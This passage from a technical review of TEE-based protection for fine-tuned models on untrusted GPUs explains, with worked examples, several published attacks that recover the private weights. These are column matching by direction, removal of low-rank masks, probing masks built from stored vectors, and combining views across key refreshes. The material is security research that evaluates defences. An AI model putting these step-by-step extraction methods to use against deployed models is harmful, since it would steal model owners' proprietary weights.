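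The mask also cannot efficiently cover attention, the step where a transformer multiplies two lists of numbers that both depend on the user's input. Suppose the values are 3 and 5 and the masks are 10 and 20. The GPU multiplies 13 by 25 and returns 325, which is the sum of 3 × 5, 3 × 20, 10 × 5 and 10 × 20. To recover 3 × 5, the TEE must subtract the other three products. It can compute 10 × 20 in advance, but it needs the input values to compute 3 × 20 and 10 × 5, and that takes more work than multiplying 3 by 5 directly.

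Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention steps with a linear version that multiplies inputs only by fixed weights. These weights need training. In the description, they are trained together with the rest of the model, but the data is not specified. If a firm trained them on private data and then offloaded them, it would again expose private training, because the mask hides the values passing through a layer but not the layer's weights.

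Later systems keep the same basic division. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) puts the adapters in SGX, along with the non-linear layers and parts of the attention and feed-forward steps, and sends other multiplications to the GPU in encrypted form. Zhang also led the TEESlice work. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a service in which several providers each keep specialist knowledge in an adapter inside a TEE, while the shared base model runs on untrusted GPUs. Each provider can then separately charge for or withdraw its own adapter.

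The alternative is still to shield everything. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, ran the base model and a private adapter together inside Intel's newer TEE. An 8-billion-parameter model produced 1.98 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 72.45 on an Nvidia H20, a data-centre GPU with its own TEE. They consider the Intel setup suitable for jobs that can wait, such as drafting minutes, and recommend GPUs with TEEs for interactive use. When Li and colleagues compared prices in June 2024, one such GPU, the Nvidia H100, cost about $30,000, while a consumer RTX 4090, which has no TEE, cost less than $2,000.

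## Analysis of a single copy of disguised weights

TEESlice requires a firm to decide what it will expose before it trains anything. A firm that has already fine-tuned a whole language model would have to start again. Most protections for language models therefore start from a finished model. They disguise the privately trained weight matrices and send the disguised versions to the GPU. The attacker then holds a complete but disguised copy of the private weights, and usually also the public base model they came from.

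The designers offload these matrices because multiplying by them takes most of the computation. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a transformer, weight multiplications take about 66% of the computation, attention about 25%, and everything else less than 8%. Keeping the weight multiplications inside the TEE would therefore save little time. *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a slowdown of 112 times for full shielding, compared with 1.49 times for its own scheme, which disguises the weights.

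### Why a fully random mask saves no work

The safest disguise adds a matrix *R* of independent random numbers to the weight matrix *W*. Zhou and colleagues call this mask "self-defeating" because, as with the digit-reading layer, the TEE needs as many multiplications to remove it as to compute the layer itself. A typical matrix in BERT, a small language model from 2018, has 768 rows and 768 columns, so removing the mask takes 589,824 multiplications for each token.

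TEESlice can do the equivalent multiplication in advance, because it masks the input and leaves the weights public. With a mask on the weights, the TEE has to multiply *R* by the user's actual input, which it does not have until the request arrives. It can't give the job to the GPU either, because an owner who sees *R* can subtract it from *W* + *R*. (ShadowNet tried to hide its masks among the disguised filters, and attackers picked them out.)

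Practical schemes therefore need a disguise that the TEE can undo with roughly one operation per column of the matrix, or 768 operations instead of 589,824. Wang and colleagues reviewed eight earlier schemes and found that seven needed only about this much work. Nearly all of the seven multiplied each column by a secret number, shuffled the columns into a secret order, or did both. The TEE undoes the scaling by dividing each output by its column's secret number, and the shuffling by putting the outputs back in order. The eighth scheme, GroupCover, mixes columns together, which hides more but leaves the TEE with a substantial part of the original multiplication.

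### Columns keep their directions

A column of 768 weights can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. Multiplying the column by a positive number can change the arrow's length, and shuffling the columns can change its place in the list, but neither changes the arrow's direction.

A three-dimensional example shows why this matters. Suppose a layer of the base model has the columns (1, 2, 0) and (2, −1, 0), and private fine-tuning changes them to (1, 2.1, 0) and (2, −0.9, 0). The TEE multiplies them by the secret numbers 2 and 3, so the GPU receives (2, 4.2, 0) and (6, −2.7, 0) in an unknown order. The attacker compares the columns' directions using cosine distance, which is 0 for columns that point the same way and 1 for columns at right angles. The distance from (2, 4.2, 0) to the first base column is 0.0002 and to the second is 1.02, so the attacker can match it to the first.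 The ratio between its weights, 4.2 to 2, is the same as in the private column, so the attacker doesn't know only the private column's length.

The attack depends on fine-tuning barely changing the direction of each column in a weight matrix. Wang and colleagues checked this on three transformers and four datasets. The average cosine distance between a private column and the base column it came from was 0.0006, compared with 0.80 for the next-closest base column and 0.995 for a random one. They explain that fine-tuning is meant to reuse what the base model has already learned, and cite earlier work showing that it changes a matrix in only relatively few directions.

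Their attack, ArrowMatch, matches each exposed column to the base column with the closest direction and estimates its length by comparing the two. It then briefly trains the resulting model on labels from the protected model, using less than 1% as many examples as the firm used. ArrowMatch matched at least 99.98% of columns correctly in the tests that measured this.

Wang and colleagues ran ArrowMatch against five schemes. For ViT-Base, an image classifier built as a transformer, the surrogates' accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 was:

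| Scheme | Disguise | Disguised weights used as they are | After ArrowMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | One secret multiplier per layer, with 20% of weights in the TEE | 2.35% | 87.77% |
| TSQP | Training that pushes weights away from the base model, then scaling | 2.08% | 86.77% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffling | 5.37% | 89.89% |
| Tempo | Scaling and shuffling | 2.77% | 89.86% |
| ShadowNet | Scaling, shuffling and added masks | 1.22% | 89.50% |

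A query-only attacker reached 44.08%, and an attacker with the undisguised weights reached 92.76%. The third column shows results from the kind of test designers had commonly used. An attacker who copies the disguised weights into a surrogate model starts from a worse position than one who ignores them and uses the base model. Over all 12 combinations of model and dataset, attackers who copied the disguised weights did about 0.62 to 0.68 times as well as query-only attackers. These results had made the schemes look safer than full shielding.

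With ArrowMatch, the average relative accuracy was 1.67, compared with 1.70 for undisguised weights. These ratios have the same weakness as those in the earlier benchmark of partial shielding. On SST-2, where a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, the query-only copy of GPT-2 was right 48.85% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A better query-only attack would lower the ratios, but ArrowMatch's accuracy would still be within 10 percentage points of the undisguised weights' accuracy in every case, and usually within two.

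Training the model differently is not an easy remedy, as TSQP shows. It adds a training goal that makes the private weights less like the public ones, but this goal has to stay weak to preserve accuracy, because pushing the weights far enough to hide the match would also discard what the base model had learned. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters did not help either. When the firm then relied on these disguises, ArrowMatch again came close to the undisguised weights.

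### Adding a shared vector

To turn the arrows, the TEE has to add something to them, and to stay fast it has to be able to subtract the effect cheaply. Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of a single secret vector to every column. If *w*ᵢ is a private column and *v* the shared vector, the exposed column is

*p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are secret numbers chosen for that column. The scheme builds *v* as a secret weighted sum of the layer's own private columns and shuffles the results at the end.

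In the three-dimensional example, let *v* be (0, 0, 1). This is simpler than the real scheme, since no weighted sum of the two private columns gives that vector. The TEE adds 7*v* to the first scaled column and −5*v* to the second, so the GPU receives (2, 4.2, 7) and (6, −2.7, −5).

To undo this, the TEE needs to multiply the input by *v* only once, however many columns the matrix has. Suppose the input is (1, 1, 1). The private columns should give 3.1 and 1.1, but the GPU returns 13.2 and −1.7. The TEE multiplies the input by *v* and gets 1. It subtracts 7 × 1 from 13.2 and divides by 2 to get 3.1, then subtracts −5 × 1 from −1.7 and divides by 3 to get 1.1.

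The cosine distance between the first exposed column and its base column has risen from 0.0002 to 0.45. The correct base column is still the closer of the two, but a real layer has hundreds of candidate columns and a much stronger mask. Wang and colleagues measured average distances of about 0.90 between columns before and after ArrowCloak, and almost 1.00 between random pairs.

ArrowMatch did poorly against the new scheme. Its average relative accuracy fell to 1.10, though individual results ranged from 0.90 to 1.33. On a desktop with Intel's SGX, ArrowCloak was on average 2.83 times as fast as full shielding. GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, took 6.4 seconds per input instead of 23.3. *Slalom*, which hides inputs but not weights, took 4.3 seconds on the same machine, so hiding the weights added about two seconds.

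### The claimed link to Learning with Errors

Besides pointing to the failure of their own attack, Wang and colleagues argued that recovering the private weights from ArrowCloak amounts to solving the Learning with Errors (LWE) problem. Cryptographers have based many encryption schemes on LWE because they believe it is hard to solve.

In LWE, someone chooses a secret list of numbers and publishes many equations about it, each with a small error. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose the secret is (5, 11), the fixed number is 97 and an equation has the coefficients 13 and 40. Then 13 × 5 + 40 × 11 = 505, which leaves a remainder of 20, and an error of 1 turns the published answer into 21. Anyone could find the secret with school algebra if the equations had no errors. Nobody knows an efficient way to find it when there are errors and several hundred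 unknowns, provided that the coefficients are uniformly random and the errors are independent of them.

ArrowCloak can be written in a similar form:

*W*(base) = *W*(exposed) × *S* + (*W*(base) − *W*(private))

The attacker knows the base weights and the exposed weights. *S* is the secret matrix that would undo the disguise, and the difference between the base and private weights takes the place of the errors. Wang and colleagues rounded all the values to whole numbers and checked that the differences roughly followed a bell curve and were spread widely enough.

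Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that Wang and colleagues' argument for ArrowCloak's security runs in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as LWE, one would have to turn an arbitrary LWE puzzle into an ArrowCloak puzzle and show that solving the second also solves the first. An efficient attack on ArrowCloak would then also solve LWE efficiently, which cryptographers believe is impossible. Wang and colleagues instead started from ArrowCloak and rewrote it to look like LWE. At most, this shows that a method for solving LWE would also break ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak could still be an easy special case of a hard problem. Factoring large numbers, for example, is believed to be hard in general, but finding a factor of a large even number is easy because 2 always works.

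The rewritten puzzle is not a proper LWE puzzle in any case. LWE requires coefficients that are uniformly random and independent of the errors. Here the exposed weights serve as the coefficients, and both they and the errors depend on the private weights. The rounding step also breaks the equation. Wang and colleagues multiply every matrix by the same large factor before rounding, which applies the factor twice to a product of two matrices but only once to every other term. For example, multiplying every number in 2 × 3 = 6 by 10 gives 20 × 30 = 60, which is false. The proof would need a further step to correct this, and the published version has none.

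Liu and colleagues then tested whether passing the bell-curve check was related to security. In a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, all 73 protected layers passed, but the attack still matched every column. In a ViT classifier, only one of 48 layers passed, and in two image generators, none of the 128 layers did. The researchers also built an artificial ViT model whose differences from the base model were drawn from a bell curve, and the attack matched 99.9% of its columns.

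Chiang and colleagues had published a related objection on July 31, 2026, in an appendix to their preprint on the MOSAIC system. According to Liu and colleagues, Chiang's group observed that if fresh, independent random errors replace the fine-tuning differences, an observer can distinguish the results from the real ones. The differences therefore cannot simply be treated as LWE errors. Neither criticism of the proof breaks ArrowCloak, because a scheme with a faulty proof may still be secure.

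MOSAIC is itself a system for sending masked computation to untrusted GPUs, and it needs a lot of computing time and memory. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested MOSAIC on one trusted and three untrusted Nvidia H200s. It needed three untrusted GPUs because the masked weights took up about 290 GB. These GPUs spent 479 milliseconds on each token, compared with 22 under *Maverick*'s own system. The two systems offer different guarantees, so the times are not directly comparable. MOSAIC also adds some noise to the model's outputs.

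### Finding and removing the shared vector

Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak itself by exploiting the structure that makes it fast. ArrowCloak adds some multiple of the same vector to each column, so the added numbers form a rank-one matrix, and shuffling the columns leaves it rank-one.

If the three-dimensional example had several hundred exposed columns instead of two, their first two numbers would mostly be small, while the third would range from large negative to large positive values. Plotted as points, the columns would form a long, thin cloud along the third axis, which is the direction of the secret vector. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds the direction of greatest spread in any number of dimensions.

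Two columns are too few for such an estimate, so suppose the attacker has already found that the direction is (0, 0, 1). The rest of the attack, which Liu and colleagues call ArrowRevelio, can then be followed by hand:

1. The attacker removes everything that lies along the shared direction, which here means setting the third number to zero. The exposed columns (2, 4.2, 7) and (6, −2.7, −5) become (2, 4.2, 0) and (6, −2.7, 0). The base columns already have a zero there.
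2. The attacker compares directions, as in ArrowMatch. The cosine distances to the correct base columns are again 0.0002 and 0.0008.
3. The attacker estimates each secret multiplier by finding the number that brings the base column closest to the exposed one. This gives 2.08 and 2.94, where the true values are 2 and 3.
4. Dividing by the estimates gives (0.96, 2.02, 0) and (2.04, −0.92, 0).

The private columns were (1, 2.1, 0) and (2, −0.9, 0). The recovered ones are about 4% too short and 2% too long, but the ratios within them are exactly right, so they contain the effect of private training and are not just copies of the base model. The attacker can't recover any change that fine-tuning made along the shared direction, because the mask covers it, but in a layer with 768 dimensions the other 767 are exposed.

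The estimate works well because the mask has to be strong to hide the directions. In ArrowCloak, the shared vector is a sum of many private columns, so it is much longer than any one of them, and it appears in every exposed column. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the mask stands out more clearly as the matrix gets wider. A larger model would therefore help the attacker, whereas larger parameters in encryption normally make an attack harder. In the three models where Liu and colleagues measured the error, the estimated direction was at most 0.032 degrees from the true one.

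ArrowRevelio needs no training and no answers from the protected model, and it took 11.5 seconds on BERT. In their own attack on ArrowCloak, Zhou and colleagues compared several disguised copies of the weights. Many schemes replace their secret numbers from time to time to prevent such comparisons, but this gives no protection against an attacker who needs only one copy.

### How closely the recovered models matched

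Liu and colleagues applied ArrowCloak, using the released code's settings, to six fine-tuned models. The attack put 99.92% to 100% of the columns in the right place. For the three classifiers, the results were:

| Model and task | Accuracy of private model | Accuracy of recovered model | Same answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
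| GPT-2, SST-2 | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The last column is more informative because two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. The recovered BERT model gave the same answer as the private one on about 199 of every 200 reviews.

Wang and colleagues tested ArrowCloak on the same three combinations of architecture and task, where ArrowMatch, using labels from the protected model, reached accuracies of only 55.23%, 73.51% and 52.87%. Dividing the accuracies in the table by their query-only results gives relative accuracies of roughly 2.1, 1.7 and 1.9. These ratios are approximate because each group trained its own private models, but the average of 1.10 that had suggested near black-box security clearly reflected the limits of ArrowMatch.

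The recovered copy of a fourth model, which outlined growths in medical images, agreed with the original on 98.35% of the output, though it was two to three percentage points less accurate. The evidence is weaker for the two image generators. Given the same prompts and random seeds, the recovered emoji generator drew the same main subject as the original, but accessories, backgrounds and outlines differed. Liu and colleagues suggest that small errors in the weights accumulate over the many steps such a model takes to generate an image. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues measured membership inference, although anyone with a close copy of a classifier can read its confidence scores.

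### Using more than one shared vector

The obvious fix is to add a mixture of several secret vectors to each column. With *r* vectors the mask has rank *r*, and removing it takes away *r* of the column's dimensions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on the BERT model, where the masked columns have 768 dimensions. They also counted the multiplications the TEE would need to undo the mask, as a share of those it would need to compute all the protected matrices itself.

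| Vectors in the mask | Columns matched | Same answer as private model | TEE's multiplications, compared with no offloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker could work out the number of vectors from the exposed columns. The spread of these columns drops sharply after the last masked direction, and counting the directions before the drop gave the right number in every layer. Even with 512 vectors, the remaining 256 dimensions were enough to match almost every column.

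The recovered models still got worse, because the attacker could not separate private training from the mask within the masked directions. SST-2 has only two possible answers, so 48.05% agreement is no better than guessing. At that level of masking, however, the TEE does as many multiplications as it would without the GPU. For a matrix with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, each extra vector adds 768 + 768 multiplications, while multiplying by the full matrix takes 768 × 768. Some of BERT's matrices have 3,072 inputs or outputs, and across all 72 protected matrices the two totals are equal at exactly 512 vectors per matrix. These totals count operations, and actual running times would depend on the device.

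The attack's failure at 512 vectors also doesn't establish black-box level security. ArrowRevelio uses no labels, but an attacker could train the partly recovered model on a few hundred answers from the protected one, as ArrowMatch does. Liu and colleagues did not report such a test at high ranks.

Some theory supports low-rank masks, but under assumptions that fine-tuned models violate. *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) studies masks that do not depend on the data they hide and that use arithmetic that wraps around. If every entry of a matrix is a random bit, a mask made from ten vectors keeps an observer's chance of guessing any given entry below 50.05%, however much computing power the observer has.

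The guarantee weakens quickly if the observer knows something about the matrix beforehand. In Cohen and colleagues' formula for this case, 20 bits of prior knowledge, as they measure it, are enough to make the bound for ten vectors meaningless. An attacker who has the base model knows far more than that about a model fine-tuned from it. Cohen and colleagues explain that an observer who sees the masked matrix can rule out every original that differs from it by more than *r* vectors' worth of change, and has identified the original if only one plausible candidate is left.

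They also proved that no such mask can provide useful differential privacy, a standard guarantee that changing one entry hardly affects what an observer sees. The guarantee has a failure term between 0 and 1, and at 1 it guarantees nothing. For random bits in a 768 × 768 matrix, with ten vectors and a common setting for the other parameter (*ε* = 1), the failure term would have to be at least 0.95. These theorems do not apply directly to ArrowCloak, which uses ordinary decimal numbers and builds its mask from the private weights, but they do show that the difficulty is not limited to one design.

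### Without the exact base model

ArrowRevelio needs a base model to put the columns back in order and estimate their lengths, and sharing the target's architecture is not enough to make a model suitable. Liu and colleagues attacked the GPT-2 classifier using a public model that had the same architecture but had been trained separately from the start. The attack placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly, which is close to what random pairing would achieve, and the recovered model was right 51.83% of the time on a task with two possible answers.

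However, an attacker who has several candidate base models can identify the right one. After removing the mask, Liu and colleagues measured how much closer each exposed column was to its best match in the candidate than to its second-best. The average gap was 0.80 for the true base model and 0.01 for the other candidate. A firm that fine-tunes a popular public model would therefore gain little by keeping the model's name secret, since an attacker can download the plausible candidates and compare them. The test included only two candidates, but their results differed greatly.

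If the firm trained its model from scratch, or started from a base model that it never released, none of the attacker's candidate base models would be the right one. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the simpler disguises might then be adequate, but nobody has shown this for ArrowCloak. The attacker could still remove the mask, because finding the shared vector requires only the exposed weights. This would leave the private columns in an unknown order, at unknown lengths and with one dimension missing. Liu and colleagues did not test whether some other method could build a working model from those columns. They also did not test a close relative of the base model as a candidate, such as an earlier release or another firm's fine-tuned version, whose columns might still point in nearly the same directions.

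## Analysis of repeated observations of one model

The attack that broke ArrowCloak needed only one copy of the disguised weights, but the owner of a device can collect far more data. When a language model generates a 500-token answer, data passes through every layer hundreds of times, and each time the owner can record what crosses between the TEE and the GPU. The owner can keep recording for as long as the device works.

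Messages that each reveal nothing can reveal a secret when combined, as happens when the TEE uses the same mask twice. A black-box level guarantee therefore has to cover everything the owner sees over the whole period of use. A query budget does not solve this, because it limits the number of answers but not the number of messages used to produce each one.

### Shuffled weights and masked inputs

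*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) protects a transformer by shuffling the rows of its weight matrices. Suppose a unit has weights 3 and 2 and inputs 4 and 5. Its output is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22. If the GPU holds the weights in the order 2, 3, the same inputs give 23. The GPU gets 22 only if someone who knows the secret order swaps the inputs first.

Each layer has its own secret order, stored only in the TEE, which rearranges the data between layers. An owner who saw the same list of numbers before and after a rearrangement could work out the order, so the TEE adds a mask. In the feed-forward part of each layer, it adds a list of random numbers *m* to a list *a* and shuffles the sum. The GPU multiplies the result by the shuffled weight matrix *W*. The TEE then subtracts the mask's effect, *mW*, and puts the outputs in the order used by the next layer.

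A list of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1 possible orders, too many for an attacker to guess the right one. TransLinkGuard reports attempts to steal five models, in 20 combinations of model and task. On average, the surrogates were 1.01 times as accurate as those built with query-only access. The TEE performed less than 0.1% of the model's computation, but this figure leaves out *mW*, which, according to the paper, the firm or the TEE can compute in advance. The paper counts operations and does not measure running times.

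### Masks made from a few stored vectors

Saini, Jiang and Liu, in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured how much time such masks take in LLaMA-3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model. In this model, *W* has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns. Computing *mW* for a fresh mask took the processor more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token for all 32 layers. After a 128-token prompt, the user waited 187 seconds for the first token of the answer.

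Preparing the masks in advance uses memory instead. One mask and its effect contain 14,336 + 4,096 = 18,432 numbers. At four bytes per number, a set for all 32 layers takes about 2.4 MB. A TEE with 128 MB of secure memory could hold 56 sets, enough for 56 tokens if it used each set only once.

The tempting shortcut is to store a few vectors, *n*₁ to *n*ₖ, along with their effects, and to combine them differently each time:

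*m* = *α*₁*n*₁ + *α*₂*n*₂ + … + *α*ₖ*n*ₖ

The TEE draws new random multipliers *α* for every mask. Combining the stored effects with the same multipliers gives *mW*, so the TEE does not need to multiply by *W* again. With *K* = 10 stored vectors, this required 0.7 MB and 0.23 milliseconds per layer, and the first token appeared after 3.61 seconds. Fresh masks were 37 to 55 times slower across the settings that Saini and colleagues tried.

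Two masks are unlikely to be the same, but all masks come from the same ten vectors. For example, suppose the TEE stores only one vector, (3, 2, 1), instead of ten. Every mask is then a multiple of it, such as (6, 4, 2) or (30, 20, 10), so the first number is always three times the third and the second is twice the third.

If the data are (5, 7, 1) and the multiplier is 10, the attacker sees (35, 27, 11). Subtracting three times the third number from the first gives 2, and subtracting twice the third from the second gives 5. Because the mask cancels out, the unmasked data give the same results (5 − 3 = 2 and 7 − 2 = 5).

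This mask hides one direction in a three-dimensional space and leaves two exposed. In general, the masks lie in a space of at most *K* dimensions, no matter how many the TEE makes. With *K* = 10 and lists of 4,096 numbers, 4,086 independent directions go unmasked. In LLaMA-3 8B, the list that the TEE masks before the GPU multiplies it by *W* has 14,336 numbers, so the same *K* leaves 14,326 directions unmasked.

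### Recovering the secret order

The attacker controls the GPU and can hand the TEE any numbers in place of the real results. Saini and colleagues use this freedom as follows:

1. The attacker sends the TEE a list of zeros, and the TEE returns a shuffled mask with no data in it. About *K* of these are enough to determine the space that contains all the shuffled masks.
2. The attacker sends a list with a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else, cancels the mask in the reply, and works out where the 1 went.
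3. The attacker repeats this for every other position.

Suppose that in the small example the shuffled masks are always multiples of (3, 2, 1). The attacker sends (1, 0, 0) and receives (30, 21, 10). The two subtractions give 0 and 1. If the 1 had stayed in first place, they would have given 1 and 0, and if it had moved to third place, −3 and −2. The TEE must therefore have moved the first number to second place.

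The attacker recovers the order of the layer's 4,096 outputs in the same way, then continues with the next layer. Undoing the shuffles gives the exact weights. This attack requires no labels and no public base model, so training the model from scratch would not help the firm, although it might help against attacks that match columns by direction.

For one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, the attack made 14,346 calls to the TEE and took about 6.2 minutes on a single processor thread. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of the larger LLaMA-3.1 405B took about 101 minutes. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer had to wait for the TEE.

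Storing more vectors only delays the attack, which took time proportional to *K* and still succeeded every time. Using a random selection of the stored vectors for each mask did not help, because the masks stayed in the same space. The TEE would need 14,336 stored vectors to leave no direction exposed, and combining that many takes about 4.5 times as many multiplications as computing *mW* directly.

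These results apply to the shortcut, not to TransLinkGuard as published. Saini and colleagues simulated a system like TransLinkGuard, with masks built from stored vectors. TransLinkGuard's designers call for a random one-time mask and do not suggest reusing vectors. A version that used a new random mask each time would withstand the attack, but like TEESlice it would need a steady supply of masks. If a server sent them, as Saini and colleagues suggest, the model would no longer work offline.

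The attack also depends on the TEE accepting invented inputs. Saini and colleagues concede that a TEE could watch for and limit suspicious requests, such as repeated zeros, though the masks would be just as predictable. A TEE that checked every GPU result, as TEESlice can, should reject most invented inputs.

Reuse also weakens checks for false results. SOTER and TSQP build their test inputs from a fixed stored set, so an owner who has watched enough runs can recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for models offered as a service, still cites TransLinkGuard as an example of hardware isolation that protects a provider's model on a customer's machine.

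### Four building blocks

TransLinkGuard keeps the same shuffled weights on the GPU throughout. Other schemes, such as ArrowCloak, replace the disguise from time to time. To study both kinds, Zhou and colleagues reduced the weight disguises of seven published schemes to four operations:

| Operation | What happens to the weights | How the TEE undoes it | Schemes that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask, *S* | A few entries change | Subtracts the effect of those entries | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
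| Low-rank mask, *L* | Each column gains a mixture of a few shared vectors | Multiplies the input by the shared vectors and subtracts | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
| Scaling, *D* | Secret numbers multiply the columns | Divides the outputs | SOTER, TSQP, ArrowCloak |
| Shuffling, *Π* | Columns or rows change places | Restores the order | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |

NNSplitter changes about 0.002% of a model's weights, or about 2,200 in a model with 110 million, and keeps the original values in the TEE. These changes ruin the model for anyone who simply copies it, but leave almost all of the original weights visible.

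LoRO changes every weight with a mask. Xiong and colleagues note that a completely random mask for a language model with 7 billion parameters would fill several gigabytes of secure memory. They reduce this to megabytes by building low-rank masks and reusing a few "cornerstone factors" for all the layers. In their tests, surrogates stolen from models protected by LoRO were 0.94 times as accurate as those from query-only access.

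A designer might hope to gain security by stacking many of these operations. Zhou and colleagues proved that every efficient combination, in whatever order and however often the operations appear, has the form

(*W* + *S* + *L*)*DΠ*

In the formula, the scheme adds the two masks to the private weights *W*, scales the columns and then shuffles them. Any of these four parts may do nothing.

The proof rearranges and combines the operations. Two shuffles amount to one shuffle, and two scalings to one scaling. A shuffle and a scaling can be applied in either order if the multipliers are rearranged to match. For example, swapping columns *u* and *v* and then multiplying the first by 2 and the second by 3 gives (2*v*, 3*u*), as does multiplying *u* by 3 and *v* by 2 and then swapping them. A mask can also move to the front, since 3*w* + 6 = 3(*w* + 2), and it stays sparse or low-rank when it does.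 The sum of two sparse masks is sparse, and the sum of two low-rank masks is low-rank, though with somewhat more changed entries or shared vectors.

An attack on the general form therefore works on any scheme in the family whose masks are within the attack's limits.

Zhou and colleagues call the formula the family's "security boundary" and describe it as the most secure scheme that the four operations allow. But the theorem is only about algebraic form and does not show that any scheme in the family is secure.

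Schemes that use other operations, such as ShadowNet and GroupCover, fall outside it. Zhou and colleagues did not attack GroupCover, but they suspect that the public base model could reveal which columns GroupCover mixes, because the scheme chooses them by how similar their weights are. Neither they nor Saini and colleagues tested *Amulet*, which claims a proof of security for the whole model. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues judge existing schemes to be either slow or insecure and propose a new one.

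### Why new keys can help the attacker

When the TEE refreshes its keys, it disguises the same private weights with new masks, new multipliers and a new order, which gives the attacker another view of them. Zhou and colleagues built an attack called Collapse that exploits the contrast between the fixed weights and their changing disguises. Their attacker only watches and never sends false results.

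An attacker who has one view can remove a low-rank mask, but loses whatever the private column contained in the masked directions. A second view with a different mask can supply the missing part. Suppose the private column is (1, 2.1, 0), and the TEE first masks the third number, so the GPU receives (1, 2.1, 7). After a refresh, the TEE masks the first number instead, and the GPU receives (5, 2.1, 0). An attacker who knows which direction each mask uses can recover the complete column by taking 1 and 2.1 from the first view and 0 from the second.

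In practice, the attacker has to find the mask directions and match up the shuffled columns before combining views. Collapse does this in three stages.

In the first stage, the attacker works out which columns in two views come from the same private column. Suppose each mask uses two shared vectors. The attacker takes 32 columns from each view and counts how many independent directions the 64 columns span. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, they span 36 directions, one for each private column and two for each mask. If one column does not match, they span 37. The attacker swaps columns in and out until the count falls to 36, then removes one column from each set and counts again to check whether those two belong together. The attacker adds the remaining columns in the same way.

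The second stage removes the low-rank masks. The attacker takes two separate groups of columns, each seen in the same two views. The groups contain different private columns but the same masks, so the directions they share must come from the masks. Comparing the groups gives four directions, two for each mask, but does not show which view each direction belongs to. The attacker therefore treats all four as hidden and fills them in by comparing two further views, whose masks almost certainly lie in other directions. This is why Collapse needs at least four views.

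The attacker uses the public base model and labels only in the third stage. The attacker puts the columns in their proper order by matching their directions with the base model, as ArrowMatch does, and estimates their lengths. Entries that differ unusually from the base model probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public weights. Finally, the attacker trains the model briefly on labeled examples, using no more than 1% as many as the firm used.

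On a BERT model fine-tuned for the MNLI task, Collapse aligned all columns between views and recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% accuracy. It also found 99.2% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed.

Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse on ten combinations of model and task. The models were BERT, an image classifier and two language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, the largest with 1.54 billion parameters. The surrogates' average accuracies were:

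| Scheme | Disguised weights used as they are | After Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.61% | 90.54% |
| LoRO | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| All four operations together | 39.69% | 89.97% |

An attacker with white-box access averaged 91.11%, and one with query-only access averaged 62.51%. In every individual case, Collapse came within three percentage points of white-box access. Combining all four operations lowered the attacker's average by only about half a point compared with the individual schemes. LoRO's relative accuracy rose to 1.45, from the 0.94 its designers reported. Collapse achieved this without exploiting LoRO's reuse of cornerstone factors in different layers, because its first two stages treat each matrix separately.

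The table gives the results of single training runs, so small differences between schemes mean little. Zhou and colleagues also tested only the weight disguises, not the complete systems. For example, they did not try to break TransLinkGuard's masked inputs, because an attacker who can match the shuffled weights to the base model does not need to.

The experiments show that refreshing keys failed to protect the weights, but they do not measure how much refreshing helped the attacker. NNSplitter, TSQP and TransLinkGuard as published use one fixed disguise, so they never give the attacker a second view. ArrowCloak does refresh its keys, but Liu and colleagues broke it with a single copy. Zhou and colleagues did not report how accuracy changed with the number of views. Their claim that more frequent refreshing "can weaken" protection therefore rests mainly on the algebra, which shows that an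 attacker can use extra views to recover directions that one view leaves hidden.

In these tests, the sparse mask stayed the same while everything else changed, but a designer could refresh the mask too. For this case, Zhou and colleagues outline a version of Collapse that repeats the counting on small random selections of rows. Selections that include a changed entry usually span more directions than those that don't, so the attacker can gradually locate the changed entries and ignore them. Zhou and colleagues give no experimental results for this version.

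Refreshing the disguise becomes a problem when each version hides only part of a secret, and a different part each time. Refreshing is not harmful in itself, since one-time masks also change with every use.

### Mixing rows and columns

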